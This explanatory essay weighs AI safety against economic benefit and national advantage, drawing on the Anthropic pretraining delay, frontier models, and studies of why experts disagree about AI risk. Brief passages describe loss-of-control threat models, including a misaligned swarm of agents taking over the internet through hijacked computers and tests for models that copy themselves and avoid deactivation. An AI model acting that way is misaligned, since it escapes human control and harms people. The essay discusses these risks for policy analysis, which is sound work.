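# Trade-offs between safety, economic benefit and national advantage in AI policy

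## The values in conflict and what a trade-off is

AI policy is the set of decisions governments and companies make about how fast artificial intelligence develops, who may use it and on what terms. These decisions often bring three goods into conflict: safety, the economic and medical benefits of AI, and national advantage, which is a state's lead over rivals in AI and in the military, economic and political power AI brings. Restraint is any policy that deliberately slows, halts or places conditions on the development or release of more capable AI. Acceleration is any policy that deliberately speeds up AI development or removes limits on it.

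A laboratory faces this choice whenever it is ready to train its next model and must decide whether to start or wait. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company did so to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour accords with human values and intentions. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

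The case for waiting rests mostly on safety. An AI system can fail by accident, and people can misuse it to break into computers or make a biological weapon. Its developers can also lose control of it, so that it acts on aims they did not give it and cannot correct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that such a loss of control could happen within six to twelve months. He wrote that a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

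The same essay begins with what is lost by waiting. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later. Buyers can also expect to pay less when software does work that used to take a professional a day. Delaying a more capable model delays some of these benefits. How much is an empirical question, since training a model six weeks later need not delay every cure by six weeks.

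A delay could also shrink the American lead over China. American AI companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which is part of why Amodei, as ABC News reported, called a six-week delay substantial. If the whole delay came off that lead, the lead would shrink by between a ninth and a quarter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the reason for protecting it: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". States that are behind reason in much the same way. Gardels, in *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, compares the European Union today with France in the 1960s, when Charles de Gaulle understood that his country could not be a sovereign player without its own nuclear weapons.

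Safety can also be a reason not to wait. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley supposed that things have about an 80 per cent chance of going right if a careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and about 60 per cent if anyone else builds it. On those numbers, a careful company that drops out alone makes everybody less safe.

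The trade-offs also involve liberty, fairness, jobs and democratic control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies him and that AI companies are the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* (2019) illustrates unfairness with an algorithm that helps courts decide on bail. The algorithm is accurate on average, but it wrongly labels black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The report also describes work as a source of meaning and identity, which people can lose to automation along with their wages.

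### The efficient frontier

The Nuffield Foundation uses "trade-off" to mean a choice to prioritise one value at the expense of another. A policy can affect two values without involving a trade-off. Each policy can be given one score for safety and another for benefits. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on both and strictly higher on at least one. A policy that no available alternative dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the scores of all such policies make up the efficient frontier. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) defines these terms for the performance and fairness of automated decisions, and concludes that on the frontier, any gain on one objective is a loss on the other. National advantage would add a third score.

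The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10. The last three columns add them up under different value weights. A value weight is how much a person cares about one good compared with another when nobody can have both in full.

| Policy | Safety | Benefits | Equal weights | Benefits count triple | Safety counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, weak security | 2 | 9 | 11 | 29 | 15 |
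| Start now, strong security | 4 | 9 | 13 | **31** | 21 |
| Delay six weeks | 7 | 7 | **14** | 28 | 28 |
| Halt for years | 9 | 2 | 11 | 15 | **29** |

Starting with weak security is a mistake for anyone who cares about safety at all, because strong security is safer and, on these numbers, sacrifices no benefits. The other policies lie on the frontier, so people who accept the same scores can still choose differently among them, depending on how they weigh safety against benefits. Someone who weighs both equally would delay for six weeks, someone who triples the weight of benefits would start at once, and someone who triples the weight of safety would halt for years.

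Now suppose that the six-week delay should score only 6 for safety and 5 for benefits. The person with equal weights switches to starting at once, by 13 to 11, although their values have not changed. Someone who saw only the decision could not tell whether the person's forecast or their values had changed.

With the revised numbers, the delay is still on the frontier, since no other option beats it on both safety and benefits, yet no weights would select it. It beats starting at once only if safety weighs more than twice as much as benefits, and it beats the long halt only if safety weighs less than benefits. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI risk and regulation, proves that the policy with the best weighted sum always lies on the frontier when all the weights are positive. It expressly does not claim the reverse, that weighted sums can reach every point on the frontier. So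 a person may consistently prefer a middle course even though no fixed weights would explain the preference.

Real policies are harder to classify. Protection against hacking and theft is a fair example of an improvement that serves one value without harming another, because it keeps dangerous models from criminals and helps a country keep its lead over rivals. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which scores the wording of AI policies from 0 to 100 against sets of criteria, found both aims in the same texts. The American defence authorisation act scored 60 for national security and 53 for safety, and the EU's AI Act scored 53 and 61. Both sets of criteria include cybersecurity, so some of the overlap comes from the method, and wording does not show that either law achieves both aims. If speed also counts as a value, even security involves a trade-off, since Anthropic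 wanted weeks to improve its own security. Once security is as good as skill and money can make it, another month of testing is a clear trade-off, because it adds some safety but gives up a month of benefits.

Other proposals would shift the trade-off frontier. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models. Outside researchers could develop safety methods on these, and the laboratories could then apply the methods to their large models. The paper predicts that this would both raise safety standards and speed up progress. That depends on methods developed on small models also working on large ones, and a government worried about its lead would have to consider that rivals could study the released models too.

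Much therefore depends on whether a conflict is permanent. The Nuffield Foundation calls a conflict a "true dilemma" only if it lies in the values themselves. A "dilemma in practice" exists only because of present limits on technology, time and resources. In a "false dilemma", people have overlooked an option that preserves both values, or the fact that they don't have to act at once. The conflict between speed and safety in AI looks mostly like a dilemma in practice, because better methods of control would let a company be both fast and safe. But someone has to find those methods first, and holding the technology back in the meantime delays its benefits.

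### The case that the goods go together

Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, director of the KIRA Center for AI Risks & Impacts, argued in Time that people do not have to choose between progress, safety and democratic participation. They were responding to a "trilemma" described by the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on new ways for groups to make decisions. According to the Project, free-market developers sacrifice safety for progress, people who favor control by a trusted few sacrifice participation for safety, and opponents of new technology sacrifice progress for participation. The Project also hoped to find a way to keep all three.

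Bengio and Privitera proposed four policies. Governments would invest in useful applications of existing AI, such as medical research and tutoring. They would fund a large international research effort on trustworthy AI. They would use binding rules to bring AI development under democratic oversight. They would also track who holds the chips needed for the largest training runs, perhaps license the developers, and require outside experts to test new models. Bengio and Privitera also warned of false polarisation, in which people overestimate their disagreements, toughen their language in response, and drift further apart.

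They did acknowledge that limiting the open release of a model that could help someone engineer a virus makes people safer but also leaves power with a few companies. They proposed restricting access to the most dangerous technology while involving many people in its oversight, which will satisfy only those who accept a say in the rules as a substitute for having the technology. They also accepted that the world might one day have to slow or pause certain kinds of AI development.

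They can be right only if the world is well inside the frontier, where it can still gain on one value without losing on another. That was plausible in 2023, when companies were spending billions a year on making AI more powerful and a tiny fraction of that on making it safe. Most of the benefits must also be available from AI that already exists or that developers know is safe. If curing a disease requires a more capable model than anyone has trained, funding existing applications will not make up for a delay in building that model.

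Safety research must also keep pace, and so far it has not. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, found capabilities accelerating while methods of reducing the risks fall behind. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio that April about his design for a safer kind of AI, relays the objection that the design may arrive too late to matter. This is a problem for the 2023 position but does not refute it, because Bengio and Privitera never expected safety to keep up without help.

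The most demanding condition concerns rivals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that it is better for everyone to show restraint than for everyone to accelerate, because risks fall, competitors keep their relative positions, and the benefits still arrive. But an actor that slows down alone may lose its position. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies, and 1,386 of those companies' employees wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The trade-off therefore depends on who is choosing, since a state can lose a good deal of national advantage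 by slowing down alone even when all states would lose little or none by slowing down together.

Bengio still hopes to have both, and in GZERO Media's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) he discussed how governments could set meaningful guardrails without stifling innovation. Amodei, who founded his company on a similar hope, wrote in November 2026 that faster progress had made "the central tradeoffs more acute". The 2023 argument is strongest for policies that nobody has seriously tried, and weakest for a single company or state that has already taken the cheap precautions and must decide whether to go on.

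### Values that people refuse to trade

Value weights presuppose that people will trade at some rate, and some refuse. A sacred value, or protected value, is one that people say nobody may exchange for money or other ordinary goods at any rate. Anthropic's limits on military work are a candidate: according to a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, the company took a contract with the US Department of Defense but ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. (A red line can also be a bargaining position, and psychologists have designed experiments to tell the two apart.)

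A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as when a company releases a model a month early for the revenue, knowing that this raises the chance that someone will use it to make a biological weapon. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. For example, if a model could speed up the search for cures, postponing it to prevent a catastrophe sets the lives of today's patients against the lives the catastrophe would take.

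The same delay can be presented as a taboo trade-off or a tragic one. Someone who talks about lost revenue makes it taboo, because the money plainly ought to be given up, while someone who begins with Amodei's father makes it tragic. The Nuffield Foundation warns that putting an economic value on a good can also change people's attitude to it, which is one of its reasons for not leaving such choices to cost-benefit analysis alone.

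### Values, forecasts or interests

People may often disagree about AI policy mainly because they weigh values differently, but this claim needs to be tested against two other explanations. They may expect different things to happen, or they may stand to gain or lose different things.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) offers support for the claim. It compares a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, with the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for acceleration and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms to marginalised groups. The first prioritises survival, the second growth and the third justice. But the study uses only one text for each camp, and it sorts the camps by how they assess risk, which is partly a factual question. The texts also mix values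 with factual claims. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute forecasts that a misaligned superintelligence will be able to destroy humanity, and Andreessen forecasts that more technology can solve any material problem.

People who want nearly the same thing can disagree about policy because their forecasts differ. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also wants the risk to be very small, but thinks this needs many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. They differ even about the six weeks, which Lifland's group expects to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The European debate that Gardels reports is also partly about forecasts. Francesca Bria, formerly Barcelona's chief technology officer, says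 that Europe and Silicon Valley differ in their values. Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of technology, replies largely by predicting that regulating first will leave Europe more dependent on American and Chinese systems, which neither of them wants.

Others look at who profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he did not think the company's earlier call for a slowdown was genuine. A related suspicion is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep out competitors. Amodei answers,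 in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. Such exemptions are much weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives than about its proposals. Self-interest also cannot explain why people with no money or office at stake disagree.

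If two people accept the same forecasts and have nothing to gain either way, but still disagree, they must be giving different weights to safety, economic benefit and national advantage. If accepting the same forecasts would end their disagreement, they were disagreeing about facts.

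## Whether people disagree about facts or about values

A simple rule for combining forecasts and value weights favours restraint when d × L is greater than C. Here d is the amount by which restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe, L is the weight a person gives to the catastrophe, and C is the benefit lost through restraint, including any national advantage. L and C have to be in the same unit. It is easiest to set C at 1, so that L is how many times worse the catastrophe would be than losing the benefit.

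| Person | d (percentage points) | L | d × L | Choice when C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 100 | 2 | Restrain |
| Ben | 2 | 30 | 0.6 | Do not restrain |
| Cara | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | Do not restrain |

Ben and Cara would give the same answer in a poll, and Ann would give the opposite one, but Ben and Cara disagree with Ann for different reasons. Ben accepts Ann's forecast but weighs catastrophe less heavily than she does. Cara shares Ann's values but thinks restraint would achieve less. Good evidence that restraint cuts the risk by 2 points would therefore change Cara's mind but not Ben's.

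Facts can still change Ben's mind. He would favour restraint if it cut the risk by more than 3.3 points. Cara would favour it without changing her forecast if she gave catastrophe a weight above 200. So what resolves a disagreement can differ from what caused it. For example, strong enough evidence can lead people with different values to the same decision.

The quantity d is the amount of risk a policy removes, so it cannot exceed the total risk but can be much smaller. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent may think that a six-week delay would do nothing to reduce it, in which case d is zero. It can also be negative, as in Roger Dearnaley's example of a careful company that drops out alone. In that case the people who care most about catastrophe have the most reason to oppose restraint.

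The other two quantities mix facts and values. C depends partly on a forecast of how much growth or how many cures would be lost through a delay, and partly on how much a person cares about them. L depends on how averse the person is to risk and on whose lives they count. The rule also does not fit people who oppose AI on moral grounds, whatever its consequences.

### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

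In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its 22 participants disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were "superforecasters" with exceptional records in forecasting competitions and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven, all experts, were concerned about the risk. The institute found them mainly through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and the effective altruism community around it.

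The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and tried to summarise each other's case. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. The two groups' final estimates did not overlap, with the most worried sceptic at 2 per cent and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

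Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, because each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Different expectations for the next few years do not seem to explain it either. The institute and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view of the disputed issue. They tested the most promising ones that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild.

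The answer should close only about 5 per cent of the gap, and it would bring the two sides closer mainly if testers do not find the dangerous abilities. In the pair of opponents that Rosenberg and colleagues use as their typical case, the estimates start 22.7 points apart. If testers find the abilities, both people become more worried, but the concerned one much more so, and the gap widens to about 30 points. If testers do not find them, the concerned one becomes less worried and the gap shrinks to about 19.

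Despite their different headline numbers, the two groups gave similar answers to some longer-term questions. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in nearly all economically relevant work. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. The groups also disagreed on other questions about what will happen: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

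The underlying disagreement was about worldview. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group started from the many animals that died out after a more intelligent species arrived, and thought humanity would survive only if a long chain of things went right. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

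Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

These disagreements are about what counts as good evidence, and they fit badly under either "facts" or "values". Someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments may care just as much about extinction, but no single observation will show that the distrust is mistaken. It is also not very surprising that eight weeks of discussion changed so little because, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, the participants began with different assumptions and then received little new evidence about what AI will do.

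### Five kinds of premise

Twenty-two people are a small sample, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses a much larger source, nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Many AI researchers and executives have given interviews of two or three hours on the podcast. Two language models independently broke each guest's statements about AI's risks and effects into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third model compared the results and made the final decision.

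Each premise is one of five types: a definition, a statement of present or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, or a value judgment. For existential risk, the models then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as incompatible, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions. For these pairs, the models searched for the premises that clashed and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

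One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of them fundamental. The first is whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and the second is whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones. The third is whether humanity's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies is any guide to a disaster that allows no second try.

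The table shows the average breakdown of disagreements in each of the three debates the study compares. The figures are shares of root disagreements, except for the values figure in the companion debate, which Koçak and colleagues describe as a share of all disagreements.

| Debate | Disagreeing pairs | Causal claims | Forecasts | Present or past facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 7,526 | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
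| Jobs | 869 | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| AI companions | 265 | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

Speakers used some types of premise more often than others, so it is fairer to compare each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises. On existential risk, facts made up 38.6 per cent of the premises but only 19.0 per cent of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 10.7 per cent of the premises and 25.7 per cent of the root disagreements. Value judgements were 16.6 per cent of the premises and 11.1 per cent of the root disagreements, so speakers disagreed over them less than their share of the premises would suggest.

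The debate about jobs is even more a matter of prediction. Optimists expect new work to replace the old, as it has before, while pessimists think a technology that can do cognitive work breaks that pattern. The debate about AI companions seems to be more about values. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, argues that conversation with an AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute her measurements, but he thinks real human interaction is preferable, and better data on loneliness would not settle that. Values account for a third of the disagreements in this debate and a quarter of the premises, but with so few speakers the difference is not statistically significant.

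Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio disagree about both facts and values. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Altman thinks the change will lead to a better and richer society and is no cause for concern, while Dalio calls for treating it as an emergency that needs a serious plan. Two of their root disagreements are causal: whether the gains will spread or concentrate, and whether the job losses will correct themselves without government help. The other two are about whether the change is desirable given the harm to social stability, and whether a change that is good on average still warrants urgent action, which are questions of value.

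Half of the root disagreement between Altman and Dalio is about values, compared with about a fifteenth in the jobs debate as a whole. This may be because Dalio's conclusion is about what to do, whereas many of the other conclusions in that debate are about what will happen. One pair can't establish this, but we would expect it from the rule, because L and C matter only once somebody has to choose.

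### From disagreement about risk to disagreement about policy

Koçak and colleagues say that disagreements about AI risk are mainly causal and predictive rather than moral, and they cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support. But both studies examine disagreement about risk, and neither was designed to explain disagreement about policy, so they don't show that people disagree about AI policy mainly because they expect different things.

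The problem is clearest in the collaboration, whose main question asked for a probability. If Ann and Ben had taken part, they could have given the same answer and still disagreed about restraint. The researchers considered four explanations for the gap between forecasts: poor engagement, different short-term expectations, different long-term expectations and different worldviews. Differences in how much people care about catastrophe were not among them, and could have affected the answers only by changing what people believed. The study therefore provides good evidence about why forecasts differ, but almost no evidence about whether people weigh values differently.

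Different forecasts need not lead to different policies either. One of the sceptics said that a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying call for the same response, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Under the rule, whether this is right depends on L, the weight given to the disaster. Suppose a policy would halve the risk, so that d is 0.5 points for one person and 12.5 for the other. If both give the disaster a weight of 1,000, d × L is 5 and 125, and both favour the policy. If both give it a weight of 100, d × L is 0.5 and 12.5, and only the second person favours it.

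The collaboration produced figures that resemble d. Participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe with and without enforced international agreements, in place by 2030, to halt AI research for at least six months. The median in the concerned group was 9 per cent with such a pause and 21.75 per cent without one, while the sceptics' medians were 0.09 and 0.10 per cent. Taken at face value, d is 12.75 points for the concerned group and 0.01 for the sceptics. With C at 1, the concerned group should support the pause if catastrophe is more than 8 times as bad as the loss of the benefit, and the sceptics only if it is more than 10,000 times as bad. On these numbers, two people with the same values could easily disagree about the pause.

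These numbers are rough, though. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the figures for a world without a pause from the other answers. They also warn that such estimates do not isolate the effect of a policy. A world that agrees to a pause probably also takes the danger seriously in other ways, which would make the pause look more useful than it is. Something alarming may also have happened in that world, which would make the pause look less useful than it is. A law requiring tests before a model's release made no difference to the median estimate in either group. Someone who accepts that would need a reason other than existential risk to support the law.

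The podcast study has a different weakness, which is that speakers often leave their values unsaid. The models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value premises from the rest of the argument, compared with 9.1 per cent of the factual premises and 4.9 per cent of the forecasts. An analysis of transcripts could therefore miss disagreements about values that speakers didn't state.

Koçak and colleagues reply that their analysis does include hidden values, because their method assumes that a speaker's argument is coherent and works out which unstated premises it needs. They found disagreements over such values in the companion debate. They also argue that participants in the adversarial collaboration had ample opportunity to raise differences in values during months of direct argument, but the collaboration still traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal models.

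The second reply is weak because the collaboration asked about probabilities. The first is better. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, though they checked only the extraction of arguments, not the sorting of disagreements into types. But a coherent argument about extinction needs only a premise such as "extinction is bad", which everybody accepts, and doesn't need to say how bad extinction is compared with how good cures for disease are. Ann and Ben both think extinction is bad, but they disagree about restraint because one gives extinction a weight of 100 and the other 30.

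The method also deliberately excludes differences of emphasis, counting only incompatible claims as disagreements. But people who weigh values differently may well sound as if they differ only in emphasis, as when one guest keeps returning to the sick and another to the unborn. So the 11.1 per cent figure is good evidence that speakers seldom contradict one another outright about what is valuable, but it probably understates how differently they weigh those values.

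Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, asking them to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation did better by 12 percentage points. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally, preferred safety more strongly. Whether respondents leaned left or right politically made no difference.

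That seems to support forecasts as the source of disagreement, since perceived risk correlates with policy views and ideology does not. But left and right are a crude measure of the values at stake. People on either side may care a great deal, or very little, about humanity's survival compared with next year's growth. The survey also did not randomly assign perceptions of risk, so it cannot show that they came before the policy views.

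### Values that shape beliefs

The rule treats d and L as separate, as if people worked out the facts before applying their values, but their values may influence which facts they accept. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, studied what he called cultural cognition, the tendency to accept or reject factual claims about a danger based on whether they suit the values of one's own group. In a 2012 study of climate change that Koçak and colleagues cite, Kahan and his co-authors found that Americans who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided along cultural lines than those who knew less. If ignorance had caused the dispute, the more knowledgeable group should have been less divided.

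In the same way, someone who dislikes government control of business has a reason to hope that AI is not dangerous, because the danger would justify that control. If the hope influences how this person reads the evidence, d comes out low. Like Cara, this person then sincerely reports a disagreement about facts, although it began as a disagreement about values. Better evidence would persuade Cara, but this person may only look for flaws in it. A distaste for large technology companies can have the opposite effect and make every alarming test result look credible.

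Some results of the adversarial collaboration fit this account. Well-informed people understood each other's arguments but hardly changed their minds, and each group gave most weight to the opinions of people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated cognition, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want, as one possible cause. But they think participants were more likely to be treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence than simply conforming. The lack of ideological division in the survey also counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which AI has already become a dispute between left and right. It counts less against Kahan's own version, which classifies people by their attitudes to hierarchy and individual freedom.

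Koçak and colleagues found that the speakers rarely disputed facts and disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. They argue that accounts based on values and culture would not predict this. That seems only partly right. A person's values can influence beliefs about the year 2100 more easily than beliefs about the present, because nothing can correct them yet. If cultural cognition were at work, it would have the most influence on forecasts and causal claims. Koçak and colleagues also worry that disagreements that are now about forecasts could become conflicts of identity and value.

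### Interests behind both

Material interests could also influence what people say about both facts and values. Suppose that Dev agrees with Ann on everything but owns shares in an AI company. His d × L is 2 and the cost of restraint to society is 1, so by that measure he should support restraint. But he stands to lose a fortune, and if his own loss raises C to 3, he will oppose it. He is unlikely to give that as his reason. He can say, and may well believe, that restraint would cut the risk by only half a point, which publicly puts him in the same position as Cara, or that people exaggerate how bad the catastrophe would be, which puts him in the same position as Ben.

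The evidence for this is limited. In the podcast study, speakers from industry were less likely to reach pessimistic conclusions. Their salaries may have influenced them, but optimists may also be more likely to join AI companies, and people inside those companies may know things that outsiders do not.

The survey gives mixed evidence on whether people's interests explain their views. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did, as one would expect if the people who gain most from AI want more of it. But support for regulating AI in general rose with income, and occupation did not predict it, even though protecting one's job is among the most obvious interests at stake. National interest shows no clear pattern either. The preference for safety was weakest in China and India, which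 Lundgren and Tallberg tentatively connect with hopes of economic growth, but it was among the strongest in the United States, whose companies lead the field.

Status can bias people as much as money can. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by admitting a mistake. Another replied that the institute had picked these superforecasters for their scepticism. Such a motive is a reason to check someone's argument more carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

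### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would give everyone the same forecast. Researchers could tell respondents to assume that a delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2 points and reduces growth by a fixed amount, and then ask whether they support it. Any remaining disagreement would come from values or interests. By varying the cut in risk, researchers could find the threshold at which each person changes sides, which would be 1 point for Ann and Cara and 3.3 for Ben. The survey by Lundgren and Tallberg varied the aims of regulation, who would carry it out and at what level, but not how much risk it would remove. However, respondents do not always accept the assumptions they are given. Someone who thinks a cut of 2 points is absurd may answer as if it were smaller.

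To detect cultural cognition, researchers could show everyone the same evidence of danger but vary the proposed remedy. Half the respondents would read that the danger calls for strict limits on companies, and the other half that it calls for a large programme of private research. The remedy has no bearing on how dangerous the technology is, so if people who dislike regulation find the evidence weaker when the proposed remedy is limits on companies, their values are influencing their beliefs.

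Participants in the collaboration also recorded how they would respond to particular events, which will allow a test of their disagreement in 2030. The median sceptic, for example, said that if METR or a similar group found the dangerous abilities described earlier, their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe would rise from about 0.1 to 1 per cent. If that happens and the sceptics find reasons not to raise their estimates, it will suggest that their view depended on something other than the stated evidence. It would not prove this, because people are poor judges of how they will react. For example, several of the concerned participants lowered their estimates in 2023 when governments began to pay attention to AI, although the group had mostly expected new policies to make little difference.

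The effect of interests is harder to isolate, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to careers in AI. They could instead follow people as they join and leave the industry, or as they acquire and sell shares. A job cannot have caused optimism that someone already had, but optimism that appears afterwards may come from money or from what the person learned at work. If people became more worried soon after selling their shares, that would suggest that money was the cause. Paying people for accurate forecasts would also help, since it gives them a reason to say what they expect. But payment works only for questions that are settled soon, and in an earlier tournament run by the same institute, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI but disagreed widely about extinction.

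## How to tell when a value is treated as beyond trading

The rule that favours restraint when d × L is greater than C assumes that L is finite. For someone who holds human survival sacred, no benefit can make up for any reduction in the chance of survival. L is then in effect infinite, and the rule favours restraint whenever it reduces the risk at all. By that reasoning, both sides of the adversarial collaboration should have wanted a pause, since even the sceptics' medians implied that it would cut the risk slightly. Someone else may hold the lives of patients just as sacred, in which case C is infinite too and the rule gives no answer.

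Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that if one survey respondent puts an infinite value on a forest, the average is infinite whatever everybody else says. So it matters whether people who say they would never trade a value mean it.

### Why some comparisons offend

*Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) gives two reasons why people balk at a comparison. The first is that it may be hard. Few people have any idea how many months of cancer research they would give up for one percentage point less risk of catastrophe, because neither they nor anyone around them has ever had to choose. The second is that the comparison can be offensive, which Fiske and Tetlock express as "to compare is to destroy". Parents who are asked to put a price on their children understand the request, but they resent it because they feel that a good parent would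 not work out the answer.

One explanation for why some trade-offs offend people is that people organise their relationships according to four different models. Under communal sharing, everyone in a group benefits without anyone keeping count, as with national defence or clean air. Authority ranking puts people or goods in order, equality matching calls for even exchanges, and market pricing lets people exchange anything at some ratio. Trade-offs within one model are usually easy. People have no agreed procedure for trade-offs between models, and they react worst when someone applies market pricing to something they share communally. Protection from an AI catastrophe looks like a communal good, while an AI company's revenue belongs to the market. That would explain why it sounds monstrous to ask how much revenue a percentage point of extinction risk is worth, even though a company that releases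 a risky AI model is in effect making that trade-off.

Officials and executives have to make such trade-offs anyway. According to Fiske and Tetlock, they avoid blame by obscuring the trade-off, passing the decision to someone else or delaying it. Fiske and Tetlock think that reasoning honestly and openly about the trade-off is likely to be the least effective strategy politically. If they are right, people who argue about AI will often not say how much weight they give to each value. This may partly explain why the models in the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues had to infer so many of the speakers' value premises.

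Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) proposes instead that these refusals express absolute rules about actions, whatever the consequences. On this account, people with such a rule would care about their own part in a wrong even when it makes no difference to the result. For example, some people say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if someone else would then buy the same shares. Similarly, an engineer may refuse to work on more capable AI, knowing that the company will hire someone else. Such an engineer might want a careful company to stop developing this AI while its competitors continue, even if that left everybody less safe.

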